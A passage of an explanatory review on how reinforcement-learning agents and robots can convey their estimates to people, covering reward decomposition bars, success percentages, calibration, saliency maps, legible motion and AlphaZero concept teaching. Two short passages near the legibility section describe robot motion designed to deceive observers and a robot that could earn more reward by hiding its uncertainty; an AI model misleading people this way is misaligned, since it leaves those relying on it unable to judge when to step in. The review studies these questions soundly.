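This understanding took effort, and people who saw the bars reported significantly more mental demand than people who saw only the maps (p = 0.007). Those with both saw 24 bars, each with five saliency maps, and felt more rushed than the separate demands of bars and maps would predict. At three of the 14 decisions, this group made the worst predictions and the control group made the best. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while a participant with both explanations tried to combine several factors and got it wrong. Some of the burden came from the design, because the group with both explanations saw more saliency maps than the group with maps alone.

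Many people who saw the bars began to predict the agent's choice by imagining what its bars would look like. They were reasoning with the agent's own quantities, which is close to what Kearney and colleagues hope for. But this didn't clearly make their predictions more accurate, and the group that saw only the bars paid less attention to the game itself. Anderson and colleagues also found no evidence that any group's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. That is not much practice, but the result doesn't support the idea that people will learn what such numbers mean just by seeing them.

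Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a clearer benefit when they asked participants a narrower question. They trained agents to drive on a motorway or play Ms. Pacman with different priorities, such as speed over keeping to the right-hand lane. Participants saw selected moments as short videos, or as still images with reward bars, then judged which of two things each agent prioritised. The bars significantly improved answers for both the 127 people who saw the motorway and the 159 who saw Ms. Pacman. People who saw the bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who saw the videos.

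In the Ms. Pacman study, the bars showed people something they couldn't have learned from the list of rewards. A power pill was worth five times as much as a normal pill, but an agent with these standard rewards concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many. The forecasts shown in the bars reflected how many pills of each kind there were.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, since the questions were about the same named parts that the chart displayed. They also trained their agents with HRA, the method that left the agent stuck beside the treasure. They say the bars reflect the agent's true decision-making policy. The bars did determine the agent's choices, but may not have matched the rewards it later collected.

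The timing of an agent's messages matters as well as their content. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* describes a cooking game in which an agent told its human partner its current subtask in short sentences rather than numbers. In pilot tests, a continuous display overwhelmed people because the agent reconsidered its subtask at every step. The researchers then limited messages to moments that mattered for coordination, at least six seconds apart.

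Even so, the 38 participants in the main experiment did no better with messages. They averaged 114 points with them and 125 without, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.136). Several people who got written messages did not notice them until later sessions. People who heard the messages improved by 11.2 points per session and people who got none improved by 5.4, but that difference could also be chance. If people can miss a plain sentence during a fast task, a chart with 24 bars is better suited to a review afterwards.

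### From a value to a chance of success

Engineers can also replace the value with a quantity that people already use. Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, argue that a robot should not justify turning left by citing a Q-value of −0.181, even if that is the highest value available. They would have it cite a 73.6% chance of reaching its goal. They describe three ways to get such a percentage:

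- Counting: the robot records how often it has taken an action in a situation, and how many of those times belonged to a successful run. If it turned left 50 times and 36 of them were in successful runs, the figure is 72%.
- Learning: the robot learns the chance of success as a separate forecast, alongside its Q-values.
- Converting: the robot calculates a percentage directly from the Q-value.

Counting is easy to explain but needs a lot of memory. It also includes the robot's early attempts, so a robot that has since become reliable would still report a low figure. The learned forecast is a general value function with a cumulant of 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and a discount of 1. The cumulant sums to 1 over a run if the robot succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average sum is the probability of success. Nobody has to translate this forecast, because an engineer chose a question whose answer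 is already in human terms.

The conversion uses this formula, where R is the total reward for completing the task:

P = ½ log₁₀(Q / R) + 1

The robot treats any result below 0 as 0 and any result above 1 as 1. In one scenario, a robot had a Q-value of 0.621 for moving right, and the full reward was 1. Half the base-10 logarithm of 0.621 is about −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, so the robot reported an 89.7% chance of reaching a table.

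The formula assumes that a low Q-value means a low chance of success. But a Q-value also falls when success is further away, because of the discount. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at its destination and nothing otherwise, and has a discount of 0.9. It can take a short route of three steps or a safer route of nine:

| Route | Actual chance of success | Q-value | Chance by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
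| Short | 80% | 0.648 | 91% |
| Safer | 95% | 0.409 | 81% |

The robot takes the short route because that route has the higher Q-value. If the robot reports the formula's percentages, its choice looks sensible, but it tells people the riskier route is safer. Reporting the actual chances would be accurate but would not explain the choice, because the robot took the route for its speed. An honest answer would need to mention both speed and risk, just as reward decomposition shows both damage and losses.

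On the three simulated tasks that Cruz and colleagues used in 2020, the learned and converted percentages were both close to the counted ones. The formula can therefore work where distance and risk rise together, but people can't assume that it will work elsewhere. It also fails when a Q-value is negative, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* (Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter, 2022) rescales the Q-values first so that the method can handle negative and very small ones, but this doesn't separate risk from distance.

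In the 2022 user study, 228 people saw images and videos of robots before and after an action, each with an explanation that cited either Q-values or chances of success, chosen at random. They rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10. Non-experts gave higher and more consistent ratings to explanations that cited chances of success. They also preferred explanations that compared the chosen action with an alternative.

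These results show that people like percentages better than Q-values, which are easy to improve on. Participants did not have to predict what a robot would do or work with one, and Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that not having them perform the tasks is a possible limitation. People might have rated the misleading 91% for the short route as highly as a correct figure.

### Confidence and calibration

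Users can check a percentage against results in a way they can't check a Q-value. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when it reports 80%, it should succeed about 80% of the time. The formula in the route example is not calibrated, because it reports 91% for a route that works 80% of the time.

A useful confidence display has to be calibrated, and its figure also has to be higher before successes than before failures, a property researchers call discrimination. A robot that succeeds on 70% of its attempts and shows "70%" before every one is perfectly calibrated, but its partner can't tell from the display when to step in. An agent's estimate of its own variance can help with discrimination, but it is not a probability of being right.

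Even a well-calibrated signal is of little use to people who never see it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can read off the probability a model gives each answer to a multiple-choice question. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared these probabilities with the confidence of people who read the models' answers and explanations. People tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate.

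The researchers then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal probability, expressing more doubt where the probability was low. Readers' confidence moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so the size of the gap may have changed.

This is some of the best evidence that people benefit from seeing an agent's internal estimates. The model's ordinary output did not show an informative signal, and people made better judgements when researchers revealed it. But the researchers conveyed it in ordinary words of doubt and certainty, which are human terms. The signal also helped people judge only whether an answer was right, and did not show them why the model gave it.

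A robot's confidence display can change what people do without changing how much they trust the robot. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai et al., 2013), people shared control of a robot whose reliability sometimes dropped. When the robot indicated its confidence, people changed how they divided control between themselves and the robot, independently of their trust in it. A study that measured only trust would have missed this effect. The result fits the view that confidence is a practical cue for when to take over, useful even to people who don't know how the robot arrives at it.

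### Saliency maps and the stories people tell about them

Values and confidence figures are outputs of an agent's calculation, while a saliency map shows which inputs affected an output. Anderson and colleagues made saliency maps for their strategy game by changing one object at a time and recalculating the agent's forecast. For example, they removed a tank, turned a friend into an enemy or altered a fort's health by 30%. If the forecast fell from 20 to 12, the object's saliency was 8. Objects with higher saliency appeared brighter on the map.

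The calculation ignores the direction of the change. A forecast that rose from 20 to 28 would produce the same bright spot, so viewers can see that the object matters but have to work out for themselves whether it makes the action more or less attractive.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that people could match saliency maps of objects in a Pacman game to the scenes they came from. But people can do this by comparing shapes and positions, without knowing why the agent moved as it did.

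Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) made the best-known objection to explaining agents with saliency maps in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They found that researchers often used the maps to support claims about an agent that were subjective or impossible to disprove. In the game Breakout, for example, the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps lit up around a gap in the wall, and people inferred that the agent had learned to aim the ball through such gaps. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the gap. If the agent had learned about gaps in general, the bright area should have moved too, but it did not do so reliably. They concluded that researchers should use saliency maps to find hypotheses and then test them by intervening.

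Some saliency maps are already the result of interventions. When Anderson and colleagues altered a fort and the forecast changed, they showed that the fort influenced the forecast. Such a map is wrong only if someone reads more into it, such as a plan or a concept like "tunnel". Still, a forecast can change a lot without changing which action ranks highest, so showing influence on the forecast doesn't show influence on the agent's choice.

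Saliency maps can also expose an agent that relies on something it should ignore. Anderson and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Greydanus and colleagues added "hint" pixels to the screen of a video game. The maps helped people without AI expertise spot agents that were attending to the hints instead of the game. This requires knowing only where the agent is looking, which the maps show well.

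Later user studies suggest that people struggle to infer an agent's goal from the parts of the screen it attends to. Septon and colleagues chose reward bars partly because a 2021 experiment had found that saliency maps added little to people's understanding of an agent. They suspect the maps were hard to read because they were shown in videos. But the highlighted images in Towers and colleagues' 2025 study of Ms. Pacman were no more successful.

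The lack of direction may be part of the reason. A ghost could be equally bright for an agent that hunts ghosts and one that is trying to stay alive, because it matters to both. A reward bar labelled "eating ghosts" would distinguish the two agents, but only because a programmer had already named that part of the reward.

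## Movement as a sign of what an agent estimates

A robot can make a forecast visible without a buzzer or a screen by acting on it where people can see. Kearney and colleagues regard the reflex, an automatic fixed response to a stimulus, as the simplest case. For example, a robot arm might pull back whenever its forecast of motor load rises above 900. Anyone who knows this rule can tell from the movement that the forecast has passed 900. A buzzer on the shoulder could convey the same fact, but the reflex also passes the influence test, because the forecast causes the movement.

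The arm's movement is easy to read because only one thing can trigger it. Kearney and colleagues give a different reason, calling reflexes "inherently explainable, because they are deterministic". But if the arm also pulled back whenever its motor overheated, it would still be deterministic, and someone who saw it pull back could no longer tell why.

Most behaviour is not fixed, and Kearney and colleagues acknowledge that many different stimuli can then produce the same response. They also acknowledge that a reflex can be hard to tell from an ordinary decision. Because users of predictive prostheses reportedly felt distrust, Kearney and colleagues would show people the predictions as well as the movement. Roboticists have also tried changing the movement so that fewer explanations fit it.

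### How a path can reveal a goal

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two easily confused properties. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot reaches straight for one of two neighbouring cups, its motion is predictable, but for much of the movement an observer can't tell which one it is reaching for.

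Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the method in full. They assume that people expect a robot to move efficiently, for example by taking the shortest path. An observer who has seen the hand move from its start S to a point Q then judges each possible goal G by

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q))

Here P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching it from a given point. A goal therefore becomes more probable as the movement reduces the remaining cost of reaching it.

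The legibility of a whole path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, with more weight on early moments:

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to *t*) f(*t*) d*t* / ∫ f(*t*) d*t*

One choice for the weight f(*t*) is the time remaining.

Suppose two cups stand 20 centimetres apart on a line 40 centimetres in front of a robot's hand, which starts midway between them. The goal is the right cup, and the cost is the length of the path in units of 10 centimetres. The hand could go straight to the cup. It could also head first for a point 20 centimetres forward and 15 to the right, then turn in towards the cup. By the formula, the observer would give the right cup these probabilities:

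| Distance forward | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 54% | 61% |
| 20 cm | 61% | 76% |
| 30 cm | 73% | 81% |

At 20 centimetres forward, the hand is equally far from the right cup on both paths, but it is further from the left cup on the second path. If the three moments have weights of 3, 2 and 1, the straight path has a legibility of 0.59 and the second path 0.69. The second path is about 11% longer.

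The robot's software finds such a path by starting with the most efficient one and repeatedly adjusting it in whatever direction raises the score. This calculation produces exaggerated movements, which animators have long used for clarity, even though Dragan and Srinivasa did not program any rule about exaggeration. Exaggeration doesn't always help. If the goal is the middle one of three cups, swinging to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup, so the direct path is the most legible.

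### When exaggeration stops working

When there are two possible goals, the calculated score can keep rising as the path bends further away from the wrong goal, but people watching eventually stop assuming that the robot is heading for either. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient the path can be.

They tested their models on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human. Some participants rated how well a movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew which of two objects the hand or dot was heading for. Legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that combined speed and accuracy, and predictable paths averaged 5.73. Random answers would have averaged 2.5. The difference between the two path types was significant (p = 0.019), but path type accounted for only about 2% of the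 variation in scores.

HERB's direct reach did not match people's expectations any better than its exaggerated one. Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they thought HERB would move, and each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The method depends on knowing what observers consider efficient, and people may disagree about that when a robot's body is unfamiliar.

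In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, Dragan and Srinivasa gradually raised the limit on the dot's path. Legibility improved up to a limit of 40 and then levelled off. They showed another 90 people only the first half of a path and asked where the dot was going. People were more confident in correct answers with a limit of 40 than with a limit of 320. At 320, they were also more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal.

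*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019), a review of 32 papers, defines explainability as giving an observer enough information about an agent's inner workings to infer how or why it behaves as it does. Legible motion only partly meets this definition. Someone who infers the goal can explain why the hand is swinging right rather than left, but not why the robot chose the cup on the right, because the value estimates behind that choice remain hidden.

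### Confidence, inability and hesitation

Movement can also suggest how confident a robot is. Zhou, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2018), in *Expressive Robot Motion Timing*, showed people a robot arm carrying a cup to hand it over. The arm always followed the same path, but its speed varied and it sometimes paused. The researchers first asked 61 people to describe the robot in their own words, to avoid suggesting what the timing might mean. Common descriptions included "careful", "deliberate" and "hesitant".

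Forty people then rated the robot with and without a pause, at two speeds. Pausing made it seem less confident, less competent and less natural. Moving faster made it seem more confident, but this effect was smaller. In another experiment with 40 people, frequent changes of speed also made the robot seem less confident. Slowing down towards the end looked better than the other changes, perhaps because people saw it as care in handing over the cup.

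Zhou and colleagues explain the effect of pauses with a model in which observers assume that an unsure robot needs more observations before it acts, and that it observes better when it moves slowly or stops. Observers can then infer the robot's initial confidence from its timing. The model's predictions correlated closely with people's average ratings, at 0.86, compared with 0.3 when the researchers fitted the model to random data. But the result covers only eight timings, and the researchers used the same ratings to set the model's parameters.

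The researchers chose all the timings, so the pauses didn't reflect any uncertainty in the robot, but people still inferred that it was uncertain. They also judged the cup to be lighter when the arm moved faster, although a robot doesn't need to move differently with a heavier object. The study shows what people infer from timing. Showing that they can infer a robot's estimates correctly would require a robot whose timing depended on those estimates.

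Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed movements for a robot that can't complete a task. If the robot has gripped a cup that is too heavy to lift, its software keeps the hand still and looks for a way to move the elbow, shoulder and base in the direction the hand would have gone. The robot raises its elbow, as if straining to lift the cup, then returns to its starting position and repeats the attempt twice.

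One hundred and twenty people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw these attempts, and the other half saw the robot repeatedly approach the object and back away. Of those who saw the attempts, 95% ranked the correct goal first, compared with 60% of the others. They also ranked the correct cause of the failure higher among five possible causes, at 1.98 on average compared with 3.02. The attempts helped most with the two tasks of pushing a shelf, because reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it.

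The method covers only a narrow range of failures. It can show that a cup won't move, but not that the robot's camera can't find the cup. It also can't distinguish a cup that is too heavy from a robot that is too weak, and Kwon and colleagues accepted both as plausible answers.

A hesitation can help settle who goes first when a person and a robot reach for the same thing. *Design of Hesitation Gestures for Nonverbal Human-Robot Negotiation of Conflicts* describes software that generates such gestures from features of human hesitation. People perceive hesitation in robot movements that imitate human ones. But a robot could produce the same gesture because it predicts a collision, because it cannot confidently predict what the person will do, or because it is programmed to be polite. The person might sensibly take their turn without knowing the reason.

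### Agents that choose readable actions

An agent can also make its goal clear through the actions it chooses. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, studied this with nearly 1,000 people recruited online. In their game, a person and an AI agent moved around a grid of 64 squares, and each could reach one of two goals. They earned points only if both reached the same type of goal, such as two stars. They could see each other move but couldn't communicate in any other way.

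The researchers first recorded 190 people playing the game and trained a network to predict their moves. It was right 79% of the time on people whose data it had not seen, compared with 45% for a model that assumed everyone took the shortest path. They used each model to represent what people expect of another player. They then trained agents with a bonus for moves that one of these models predicted would help people infer the right goal.

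In the next experiment, 300 people watched four to eight moves and guessed the agent's goal. They were right only about 55% to 60% of the time, slightly better than chance, when the agent had not learned to be readable. They did better with both kinds of readable agent, and best with the kind trained using the model learned from real players rather than an assumption of perfect efficiency.

In the last experiment, which measured teamwork, Yu and colleagues divided 400 people into five groups, each of which played 30 games with a different kind of agent. The agent that did best had trained with a simulated partner that inferred its goal and responded. It did significantly better than an agent trained on a model of people's behaviour alone (p < 0.0001). Its readable moves helped only if the partner was reading them. In simulations where the partner ignored its moves, it scored lower than the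 agent trained on the behaviour model alone (0.58 against 0.63).

This supports the first half of the 2022 claim, although here people saw only the agent's moves. The teamwork experiment did not ask people what they thought the agent's goal was, so the evidence that they understood it comes mainly from the guessing experiment, which used different agents. Moves can steer people as well as inform them. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a person and an agent need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The agent heads for the hydrant so that the person will fetch the extinguisher.

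More recent work, including *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), still uses the legibility score. The difficulty is deciding how much exaggeration a situation needs. *Legibot* (2024), which improved people's predictions of where a simulated restaurant robot was going, acknowledges that balancing legibility against efficiency is hard. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier system for ignoring how ambiguous the surroundings are and making people tune the exaggeration by hand.

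*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as their uncertainty increases. If movement can't resolve an ambiguity, the robot should give way or ask for clarification. This is sensible for safety, but an unsure robot might then look smoother and more routine than a confident one, so people would need some other cue to its uncertainty.

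### Evidence and performance

People need little or no training to interpret movement, which is its great advantage. Kwon and colleagues' participants recognised a failed lift without learning a code. But people interpret movement using habits learned from humans and animals, so they may think a robot is unsure when it has paused because its network connection is slow.

Designers can adapt to these habits, but the resulting motion may resemble what the robot is doing less closely. Kwon and colleagues also tried making the robot's joints imitate how they would have moved in a successful lift, but this lowered the elbow, which did not look like lifting at all. They chose the version with the rising elbow because it looked right, although raising the elbow does nothing to lift the cup.

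When a robot slows down because it is still gathering information, the delay is something like Grice's photograph, since it is a by-product of the robot's uncertainty. A pause that an engineer adds to make the robot look unsure is more like his drawing. That pause can still be accurate if the software adds it only when the robot's confidence is low, but an observer can't tell from the pause whether the software does this.

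*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to movements that deliberately mislead people. In the example with two cups, the hand could first swing left and then turn back to the cup on the right. When the hand was halfway forward, the observer would be 76% sure that it was reaching for the left cup.

The influence test can show whether a robot's movement is still evidence of its confidence. If lowering its confidence makes it slow down and raising it makes it speed up, people can learn something about its confidence from its timing. The training reward also affects whether movement is informative. Yu and colleagues' bonus depended on the inferred goal matching the real one, which gave the agent a reason to be readable and accurate. A robot rewarded instead for how confident or trustworthy people thought it was could get more reward by never pausing, however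 unsure it was.

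## Codes and concepts that people learn from machines

Designers can leave a signal more or less as the machine produces it and have people adapt to it, either by learning a code or by acquiring a concept that only the machine had before. If people can do this, signals don't need to start out in human terms. Kearney and colleagues make a similar claim.

### Codes that agents develop among themselves

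Agents that train together can develop a code that nobody designed. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, trained teams in which each agent saw only part of its surroundings, so the team did better if its members shared information. At each step, an agent's software does the following:

1. A neural network with a memory combines the latest observation with earlier ones.
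2. A gate determines whether the agent sends a message at all.
3. If it does, another part of the network picks one token from a limited set.
4. The other agents average the messages they receive and use the result in choosing their actions.

At first, the tokens mean nothing. Suppose one agent is lost and happens to send token 4 more often from the top left corner than from elsewhere. Agents searching for it will earn more reward if they respond to token 4 by heading for the top left, so training strengthens both habits. The sender and receivers end up with matching rules without ever agreeing on them. Another training run could pair the tokens with different places.

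Karten and colleagues compared two ways of encoding tokens. In a one-hot code, each token is a list of zeros with a single 1, so every token is equally far from every other. In a prototype code, each token is a point in a continuous space, so some tokens are closer together than others.

Agents used each code in a game where a parent searches for a lost child on a grid of 81 squares. With prototypes, the agents used nine tokens, each for a different patch of the grid. Tokens that were close together tended to stand for nearby patches, and the distance between tokens accounted for about half of the variation in the distance between places. In the one-hot code, it accounted for none. A person who knows what two prototypes mean can therefore make a reasonable guess about one that lies between them, but has to memorise one-hot tokens one at a time.

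### Looking for a lost child

Karten and colleagues then replaced one of the two agents with a person. A panel beside the grid showed numbered tokens, with similar prototypes placed close together. People with the one-hot code saw the same layout with the tokens shuffled, so the experiment compared a meaningful map of the tokens with a scrambled one. Nobody told participants what any token meant.

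The researchers recruited 106 people online and kept 76 after screening. Each person played 20 rounds as the child and 20 as the parent. As the child, they chose one token to send and then watched a replay of the agent's search. As the parent, they saw one highlighted token and steered with the arrow keys until they found the child or had taken 20 steps.

Teams needed an average of 12.74 steps with the meaningful map and 13.64 with the scrambled one (p = 0.017). Most of this difference came from rounds in which people sent the tokens. Those rounds took an average of 13.09 steps with the meaningful map and 14.54 with the scrambled one. The difference was not significant when people had to read the tokens. Reading is more relevant to explanation, because the agent has the information and the person has to understand it.

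Karten and colleagues suggest that human parents kept exploring when a message was poor, while the agent relied on the message. If so, the number of steps is a weak measure of how well people read the tokens, because a good searcher can find the child without them.

The evidence of learning is also indirect. People responded faster with practice, and in the child role this trend was stronger with the meaningful map (r = −0.24) than with the scrambled one (r = −0.08). Getting used to the controls should have helped both groups, so the difference suggests that people with the meaningful map were learning something about the tokens. But the teams' scores did not clearly improve over the 20 rounds. A short test in which people pointed to the grid patch each token stood for would have been more informative.

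### Fewer messages at a junction

A second experiment tested how many messages people could use. In it, 126 people each drove one car through a junction with five to nine cars driven by agents. No driver could see the other cars. Software translated the agents' tokens into warning triangles on the squares where another car was likely to be, so the human drivers did not have to learn a code.

| Limit on agents' messages | Person's car arrived safely | Average response time |
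|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 1.12 s |
| 50% of steps | 80.1% | 0.98 s |
| 30% of steps | 79.1% | 1.16 s |

Karten and colleagues report that the differences in safe arrivals were significant (p = 0.026). However, they treated about 2,400 trials as independent even though each person contributed around 20, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value indicates. When agents drove all the cars, success fell slightly with fewer messages, from 95.9% to 93.1% at the lowest limit. An amount of information that suits machines may therefore be too much for people.

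The agents also sent the same token whether they were about to move or to brake, so someone who read the code perfectly would learn roughly where a car was, but not why it stopped. The tokens developed because they helped the cars avoid each other, and agents that all follow the same policy have little need to explain themselves.

### Signals that change while people learn them

These agents had finished training before anyone encountered them, so their codes stayed the same. When a device keeps learning, its signals can change, but the device and its user can also adapt to each other.

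A 2023 paper in Parker's dissertation calls the benefit of such a shared history *communicative capital*, the resources for mutual understanding that partners build up by interacting. One of its comparisons is with guide dogs. A handler and a dog that have worked together for years can rely on signals that would mean little to a stranger. The word "capital" suggests that early effort brings later benefits, but if a device changes what its signal means, some of what the user has learned is no longer useful.

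In one experiment, Parker tried to stop a robot arm's software from "forgetting" an obstacle once its warnings kept the user away. The software checked its forecasts for positions slightly ahead of the arm, so it could warn the user before the arm reached the place where it had learned to expect contact. With this change, the one human participant made fewer repeated contacts. But even with the longest look-ahead tested, the participant hit the obstacle again late in one trial, and Parker warns that forgetting could still occur over longer periods.

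The dissertation's last two experiments focus on the person. In one, the Frost Hollow test in virtual reality, the only participant put the most trust in agents that gave correct warnings early on. In the other, Parker had 16 people without limb differences wear a robot hand controlled by their muscle signals. They moved flexible cups across a table and tried not to crush them. If the load on the hand's motor became too high, they heard a sound that meant the cup had "broken".

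Everyone did 30 movements without warnings and then 30 with them. For eight people, a warning sounded when the load passed a lower threshold. For the other eight, it sounded when a learned prediction of the load passed that threshold. This second group got no warning of their first few crushes because the software was still learning to predict the load.

The direct warnings reduced crushes much more than the learned ones did, and people who received direct warnings also worked faster. Eye tracking showed that people with learned warnings looked at the cup earlier while reaching for it. Parker suggests they may have felt more confident, but notes that the warnings could not help until the person had gripped the cup. With dozens of possible measures and eight people per group, this is weak evidence.

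Parker had expected people to become suspicious when the promised warnings didn't come. They noticed, but most moved past it and later said in interviews that the warnings had improved. One said the system "took a bit to get dialled in". The Frost Hollow participant's account differs, perhaps because he had encountered dozens of newly started agents and could compare them, while the people with cups encountered only one.

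But people were poor at judging what the device was doing. Most of those with direct warnings also guessed that they had the learned kind, because their warnings felt inconsistent. One of them said that every warning had come with a crush, but the records showed 13 warnings and only 6 crushes. Another participant, who had disliked the learned warnings, agreed that they appreciated the adaptation after the interviewer described it, though Parker acknowledges that the question was somewhat leading.

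Participants used the warnings to learn how hard to grip. They tried to stop closing the hand just before the warning would sound, rather than waiting for it, and combined the signal with the shape of the cup and the feeling in their muscles. This knowledge of cups and grip force may be valuable communicative capital for someone with a prosthesis, but the interviews give little reason to think that participants understood how the software produced its warnings.

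### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

A chess program is a harder test because its internal signals determine its moves. AlphaZero, developed by Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. Its network estimates how promising each move is and how likely AlphaZero is to win, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore sequences of moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that strong players lacked and then teach them to people. *PNAS* published a version of the work in 2025.

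The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's activations, represented by a list of weights. To find one, they took a position and compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero favoured with sequences that its search had rated lower. They looked for weights that gave the favoured sequence a higher score at each step, using as few of the activations as possible.

Suppose a layer computed only three numbers, and at some step they are (0.8, 0.3, 0.5) in the favoured sequence and (0.2, 0.6, 0.5) in a weaker one. The weights (1, 0, 0) give scores of 0.8 and 0.2, so they separate the two sequences using only the first number. The third number doesn't help because it is the same in both. The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 numbers, and the weights had to separate the favoured sequence from several weaker ones at many steps. For plans that prevent something,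 such as losing a piece, the researchers looked for weights that gave the favoured sequence a lower score.

They then applied two filters:

- Teachability: an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the final version's moves in positions involving the concept, trained on examples of it. The researchers checked whether it then chose those moves in new positions, and whether it learned more than a version trained on random positions. Choosing suitable students for this test eliminated 97.6% of the concepts.
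- Novelty: they fed 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

The novelty filter shows that an idea is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. This doesn't prove that no human knows the idea, since a player might know it but rarely get a chance to use it.

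There is also some evidence that such directions influence AlphaZero's choices. When the researchers strengthened directions for known human concepts, such as vacating a square for another piece, AlphaZero solved more puzzles that required those concepts. The influence test calls for this kind of intervention, although the researchers did it with concepts that already had names.

### Teaching the grandmasters

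Four grandmasters, all among the strongest players in the world, each studied three or four concepts in three phases. They first attempted four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with the sequence of moves AlphaZero recommended. Finally, they attempted four new puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Puzzles in each test |
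|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, these percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 after it. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle after the lesson than before.

All four grandmasters improved, which is encouraging because they received only examples of the concepts, without names or definitions. But the study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions. Schut and colleagues made that comparison only for the student network. They also acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier for some players.

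The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell what the grandmasters learned. Several described AlphaZero's ideas as unnatural or hard to spot. After seeing a dozen such solutions, a player might have become more willing to consider strange moves, which would be useful but would not require grasping any particular concept.

### When the right move is not enough

One puzzle shows what understanding might look like. The grandmaster moved a bishop straight to its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward to provoke a pawn into advancing, and planned to bring it back to the natural square afterwards. The advanced pawn left Black's king more exposed, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White in one line of the search. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained that AlphaZero's move was clever because it provoked the pawn.

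This explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?", and the same player's score on the concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four. But the explanation came after the player had seen the solution, and it covers only that position, whereas the concept was supposed to be whatever that position had in common with the others.

A player can also choose the correct move without fully understanding the concept. In a puzzle about valuing space over material, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's pawn move before any teaching but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan. After the lesson, the player failed a new puzzle on the same concept. Conversely, in the final test, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one, which counted as an error.

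Even describing what the grandmasters were supposed to learn is difficult. Schut and colleagues interpret each concept partly by relating it to named ones. The concept in the bishop puzzle, for instance, was connected with gaining space and recapturing pieces. Such a description is a plausible summary, but the concept itself is a long list of weights, and a player could follow the summary and still disagree with AlphaZero in some positions.

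Those positions would make the best test. Researchers could look for cases where the weights and the grandmaster's description of the concept lead to different moves. They could also ask the grandmaster to change a position so that AlphaZero would abandon the plan, then let AlphaZero play it. A grandmaster who could make such changes for a concept they had studied, but not for one they hadn't, would have learned more than a general preference for unusual moves.

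### The case for new words

The grandmasters could use what they had learned, but they had no word for it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words, or neologisms, to understand AI systems. They assume, without proving it, that people and machines categorize the world differently, so even a machine concept that resembles a human one will not match it exactly. As support, they point to examples such as AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised expert players.

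If the premise is right, existing descriptions of a network tend to be either too detailed to use, like an exact account of its calculation, or too vague to predict particular moves, like the statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position. Successful words fall between these extremes. People don't have a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, because they would hardly ever use it, and a word like "thing" applies so widely that it conveys little.

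People are also less likely to assume that they already know what a new word means. They can combine it with other words, for example to ask for an answer that has the new quality and is short.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems which surpass people will widen the gap, because people by definition do not know how to do what those systems do. They are responding to the objection that the gap will close by itself as machines improve and become more like people. They also note that biologists have mapped the entire nervous system of a small worm and still do not understand the worm, in response to the suggestion that researchers could map every part of a network instead.

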